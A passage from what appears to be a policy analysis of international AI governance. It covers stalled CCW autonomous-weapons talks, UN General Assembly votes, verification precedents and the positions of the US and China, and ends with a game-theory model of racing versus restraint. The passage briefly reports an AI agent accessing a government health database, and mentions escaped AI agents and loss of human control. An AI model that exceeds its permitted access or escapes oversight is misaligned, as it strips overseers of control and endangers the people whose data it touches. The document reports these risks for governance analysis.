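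*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes how two meetings on existing protocols, on 12 and 13 November 2026, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and it wanted the whole observer session to stop if any party complained that an observer was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

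The same dispute disrupted the opening of the review conference on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). An AI treaty body with these rules would be just as vulnerable to disruption. A government that wanted to prevent discussion of one of its developers could object to the list of speakers without mentioning the developer.

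### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft decision through the week. Løvold's support for a treaty influences the commentary, but the wording changes are specific enough to show what the majority gave up.

| Time | What the draft would have decided |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
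| Thursday evening | Brackets offer "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
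| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that talks will continue until 2028. They may produce a binding protocol, but turning the instrument into one would again require consensus, so Russia and the United States can still veto it.

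Reports differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc says Russia blocked the negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition. Løvold's account supports both versions. The two countries weakened the draft together during the week, but the final objections, to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly came from Russia in the last hours, when the United States may no longer have needed to object.

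Their stated positions in September also differed. Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons, saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more sessions each year, but did not rule out an instrument. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules within the convention under a mandate that every party could accept. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for whatever could win consensus.

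### What the General Assembly's votes add

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has also taken up autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has passed a resolution on them every year since 2023. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has published the vote totals, beginning with *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
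|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Five, including Russia and the United States |

China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. The United States voted in favour that year (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023) but voted against in 2025. On the same day, it also opposed two related resolutions on military AI (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). In 2026 the number of states in favour rose again, to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

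In 2025, 92 per cent of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolution. In the CCW, a single party, less than 1 per cent of the membership, could have blocked the same text. But the states that opposed it or abstained include several of the most active developers and users of military drones, so the totals are better evidence of how widely states want rules than of whether the rules would restrain anyone.

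The resolutions do not bind Russia, but they can start work that a consensus forum would prevent. The 2023 resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General that drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The next resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

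The Assembly could also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and let it decide by vote, but so far it has not. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. This left the next step to the forum where Russia has a veto.

### The verification protocol for biological weapons

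The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest such programme in history. In 1994 the parties set up a negotiating group, open to all of them, to strengthen the convention with a legally binding protocol.

By spring 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. It would also have created an organisation to visit some of these sites at random and investigate suspected violations.

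On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, even with further changes. He argued that it would not catch or deter a country determined to cheat, and that visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. An inspector who found nothing suspicious would learn little, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make anthrax, and a plant can clean its tanks before visitors arrive.

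Supporters of the protocol accepted that visits could not prove that a country was complying, but they thought declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, because a government that cheated would have to keep its false account consistent across many sites and years. Some also blamed American negotiators for helping to weaken the inspections, which the United States then rejected as too weak.

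The group worked by consensus, and the other states were unwilling to finish the protocol without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The parties suspended the conference for a year, and the negotiations never resumed.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not, and its mandate runs until the next review conference, due no later than 2027. In 2026, 25 years after the American rejection, the convention still has no verification system. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

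The American objections also apply to AI, since a data centre can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next, and AI developers have secrets to protect. But inspectors could track chips more easily than biological equipment, because a small fermenter is easy to hide and a culture can grow back from a few cells.

The companies' attitude also mattered. The American chemical industry helped design and test the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported the treaty, whereas drug companies lobbied against biological inspections. Governments that want inspections of AI developers would benefit from involving the companies before the treaty text is finished, though the companies would probably ask for weaker inspections in return.

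### Treaties made without the major powers

States can leave a consensus forum and write a treaty elsewhere. According to Løvold, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare to do this for autonomous weapons. There are three main precedents for such a move.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

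Parties to the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. Recorded annual casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen above 6,000, largely because of wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

The treaty has also started to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A cap on AI capabilities would come under similar pressure if a party's main rival stayed outside it. This would probably happen sooner, because a rival's progress in AI could threaten countries that do not share a border with it.

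The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, began after the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006. Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. By the end of 2023, its parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine.

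The cluster munitions treaty may also have affected a company whose government had not signed it. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, citing the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Pressure on customers and investors might likewise influence an AI developer whose government had refused to sign a treaty. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, while frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

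The General Assembly convened the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by majority vote. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in 2021 and has more than seventy parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and nobody has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope to make the weapons less acceptable over time, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them.

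The results varied mainly with what the members had to give up. Many parties to the mine and cluster munitions treaties owned the weapons and destroyed them, while the parties to the nuclear ban treaty had none. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would be closer to the nuclear case, because its members would have few frontier training runs to limit. But they could refuse to host data centres for such runs or to sell chipmaking equipment, which would give them more influence over those two countries than any state without nuclear weapons has over the nuclear powers.

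### The case for consensus and the case against it

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that have the weapons in the talks. Japan stressed in September that the CCW's members include the major players, and South Korea warned that rules made in competing forums would be less effective. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but opposed moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty adopted by vote would have given these countries clear rules sooner, but Russia would have been free to ignore it.

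Consensus has sometimes produced real limits. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban. It covered one type of weapon with limited military value, so it is a better precedent for banning a single dangerous AI ability than for a general cap on AI capabilities.

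Long talks can also change countries' positions. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both countries objected to references to human control. In September 2026, both accepted a report that requires human control, though the report is not binding.

The consensus rule can also protect smaller states. In 2011 the United States and other military powers backed a CCW protocol that would have allowed newer cluster munitions. About fifty states, many of them parties to the complete ban, rejected the protocol because they thought it would make the weapons legitimate again. They might have lost a majority vote. If an AI treaty had the same rule, countries without frontier developers could block a deal that the United States and China had written for their own benefit.

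However, a consensus rule protects a state that wants no agreement much better than one that wants a different agreement. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus in the CCW has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Other forums have had the same problem. In May 2026 a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, according to VOV World's *International community commends Vietnam's chairmanship of 11th NPT Review Conference*. COPUOS, which also works by consensus, has not produced a treaty since 1979.

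The drafters of an AI treaty could limit the damage by requiring consensus for new duties but deciding agendas, speakers and other procedural matters by majority vote. A powerful state could still refuse a cap but could not stop the others from discussing one. The drafters could also let an expert group's mandate continue until the parties vote to end it, so an approaching deadline would not favour a state that wanted no result.

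The CCW provides a partial way round the rule. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 parties that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Some of them might hesitate to use the procedure against the wishes of Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Even if a majority agreed to a conference over Russia's objection, Russia could therefore claim a veto over its result.

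## Where the United States, China and other states stand

A better voting rule would not produce a treaty on AI capabilities if the United States and China did not want one. Both governments stated their positions at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

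### Guterres and Trump at the General Assembly

In mid-September Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "pace the frontier". Under the proposal, developers would slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. The three did not help work out the details, Stokel-Walker reported, and Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea.

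In his farewell address on 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world needed to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to add safeguards. The phrase doesn't specify what pace would be responsible or who would decide. A week earlier, he had told reporters that the countries with the most advanced AI should contact one another and agree on common guardrails. He also thought a serious international summit would make sense "at the right moment", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

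President Trump spoke less than an hour after Guterres. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reported. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed, and said America was winning the race with China. The week before, he had called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax".

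### The Security Council meeting

France, as president of the Security Council for September, convened a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

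Three company heads and a co-chair of the UN scientific panel briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests.

| Speaker | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
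| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, ways for states to assess models and verify commitments, common safety tests, and notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, stronger standards for disclosing incidents, and more open-source AI |

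All four wanted better incident reporting, but none asked for a fixed cap on capabilities. Altman came closest when he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. An auditor would have to judge that evidence, as one would under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Altman also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

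Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids this but has no inspections, so the verification he asked for would add more than the ban. Delangue's preference for open-source AI would be hard to combine with a cap, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Open-source AI also suits his company, whose business is sharing such models.

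The five permanent members gave very different answers. The table draws on *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency.

| Member | Answer |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together under the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent; Britain will seek a single set of global standards through the G20 |
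| United States | Worries about control do not justify a pause or a new global governance structure |
| China | Countries should cooperate, choose their own AI technology and avoid exclusive groups |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could have vetoed a binding resolution. France and Britain wanted common rules, but the United States had rejected a new structure to administer them, and Russia wanted each state to set its own rules.

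### The White House accord and its auditors

The United States is willing to discuss AI safety but objects to an international body with authority over its developers. It voted against the UN panel's members in February partly for that reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and invited allies and partners to share in the benefits of American technology. The United States has also agreed to talk to China about AI incidents.

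Within the United States, the Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

In December, deadlines were added to the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they know the standards. Even so, the accord includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Declaration.

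These audits could later supply evidence to an international scheme, but other governments would need to know what each auditor had examined. A review of internal controls can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but not whether a model can break into a power grid. To be useful in an audit register, the American reports would also have to include tests of the models.

Governments could agree to recognize one another's audits. The United States might find this easier to accept than a treaty body with its own inspectors, because it would not require an international authority over American companies. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes templates for such mutual recognition and a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

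Aviation shows the risk of relying on another country's checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and other regulators largely accepted the result. After the second of two crashes, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. Foreign governments would have similar doubts about an AI audit if the developer had chosen and paid the auditor.

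The closest precedent involving China comes from accounting. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A country can therefore gain access to a rival's audits, but the United States had a strong threat to use. Neither country can put the same pressure on the other's leading AI developers, although control over chip exports gives the United States some leverage.

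### China's plans and the organisation in Shanghai

China presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing based on levels of risk and supported UN discussions about an international AI institution. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added calls to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Neither document proposes a limit on capabilities or foreign inspections of Chinese data centres.

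Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, repeated most of these ideas at the September meeting. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said people must keep the final decision when armed forces use AI. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In November he told the Council that states should not overstretch "the concept of national security" or erect technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He probably meant American export controls on chips, among other things.

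China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian Call. Some of the Call's demands, such as sharing incident reports, are close to China's own proposals. But the Call also asks states to explore an institution that could enable verification, and China has not offered to let foreigners verify anything. China may also have been reluctant to join an initiative started by two NATO members.

China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*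 (2026) reported that eight more countries soon joined, that most members come from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that WAICO had yet to settle its leadership and governance.

WAICO has a founding agreement and a permanent headquarters, which most proposed AI institutions lack. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its stated aims as cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not commit members to any limit on models. WAICO is also outside the UN system, although Fu insists that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Guterres attended the signing, but the United States is unlikely to join a body that China founded and hosts.

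### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington began on the day of the Security Council meeting and ended on 25 September. The two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could help prevent problems from escalating.

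The United States and China announced their AI dialogue under different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The different names matter little, but the two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident.

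On 10 November Bessent said the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, with the November talks still to come, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

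In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before they face a crisis over AI.

The convention on nuclear accidents is a precedent for extending such a channel to other states. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments then negotiated a convention on early notification under the IAEA, which they adopted that September and which entered into force in October. Its parties must report an accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country, but they accepted no new limits on their reactors. A similar convention on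 AI incidents would fit what all four speakers asked the Security Council for, and the United States and China have already accepted the principle between themselves.

### States without frontier developers

For most governments, a deal between the United States and China would not address who gets access to AI or who writes the rules. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. More than 150 have no computing hubs for AI work. American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for such work.

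A cap on capabilities would affect even countries where nobody is training a frontier model. Suppose a hospital in Ghana uses an American model to read X-rays. A cap might delay a better version, and an American export rule could cut off access to the current one. A low compute threshold would also prevent Ghana's universities from later training a large model in local languages. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto over smaller training runs, which other governments could reasonably see as excluding them.

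The same governments have reasons to want limits. A hospital that depends on foreign software, for example, has few ways to defend itself against an AI agent's attack. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the UN in September that the cost of "today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe", AsiaOne reported. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave these countries a place to raise their concerns. Stokel-Walker reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. At least 88 of the delegations came from countries that did not already belong to another initiative, since only 75 UN members did.

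The Global Dialogue has a wide membership but little power. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the scientific panel. It meets for two days a year, does not negotiate treaties, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI skills at the Geneva meeting. *From Shanghai to the World* (CISS, 2026) reports that China has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Such help could become part of a treaty bargain, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did, but a country that can get it from China without accepting limits has less reason to accept them.

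Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to prepare a single agreement with six annexes, including one on evaluating frontier models and one on access to computing power. They argue that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but only the UN can bring all the affected governments together. Combining the subjects would give poorer states something to bargain with, but it could also delay the safety annex while states argued about money. The Dialogue does not negotiate, so it would first need a new mandate.

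The General Assembly could provide one in 2027 or 2028, when it reviews the Dialogue and the scientific panel. But Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on convincing the United States, which he called "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, said the power to slow or stop AI development lay with a few companies and the governments that host them.

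A more modest mandate might win wider support. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, would leave to national governments whatever they can handle themselves and have the UN concentrate on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, after which he will not be in office to argue for either mandate. The Security Council must recommend his successor, so the United States and China could each veto a candidate whose plans for AI they disliked.

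### When each side would prefer restraint

A simple game helps explain why two governments might both fear an AI race and still take part in it. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to limit their most capable models or to race. The table gives invented values for the four outcomes. The American value comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
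|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China both prefer mutual restraint, which scores 4 for each, to an open race, which scores 2 for each, because a race is expensive and dangerous. But they face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each.

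Verification can change the result. Suppose the two countries have agreed to restrain, and inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. The other side then races too, and the cheater gets only the value of an open race, *r*. On average, cheating is worth *rd* + 5(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth 4, so it is the better choice when:

*d* > 1 ÷ (5 − *r*)

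If *r* is 2, inspectors need to catch more than a third of secret projects. A government that thinks it is ahead will value an open race more, so inspectors will need to catch a larger share.

| What the government believes | Value of an open race (*r*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is behind | 1 | Over 25 per cent |
| The two sides are level | 2 | Over 33 per cent |
| It is somewhat ahead | 3 | Over 50 per cent |
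| It is well ahead | 3.5 | Over 67 per cent |
| It will win, and the danger is small | 4 or more | No rate is high enough |

Trump's public statements fit the last row, since he says America is winning and calls the danger a hoax. If he believes both, better inspection technology will not change his mind, though evidence that the danger is real might. If a government came to think even the winner could lose control of its models, and lowered the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, it would prefer restraint even without inspectors, as long as it expected the other side to show restraint too.

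A state's expectation that its rival will keep its promise matters even when verification is good. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will do so. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of secret projects, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) to a state that is level with its rival, and racing is worth 2.6*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above 22 per cent. If inspectors catch only half of secret projects, *p* must be above 67 per cent. For a state that is somewhat ahead, the threshold is 50 per cent even at the higher detection rate.

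The trailing country is not always easier to persuade. China might fear that a cap would keep it permanently in second place, particularly while the United States restricts China's supply of chips. If that fear led China to value mutual restraint at 3 instead of 4, the detection rate it needed would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. The United States could lower that rate by relaxing its chip controls as part of the agreement, but many American officials see those controls as the source of their country's lead.

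Governments choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back, so each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. This threat works well in trade, where a country can usually recover from a year of unfair tariffs. It would be weaker in AI if a few months of secret work produced a lead that the other side could not close. A channel for reporting AI incidents avoids most of this problem, because a warning about an escaped AI agent can help both governments even while they are racing.
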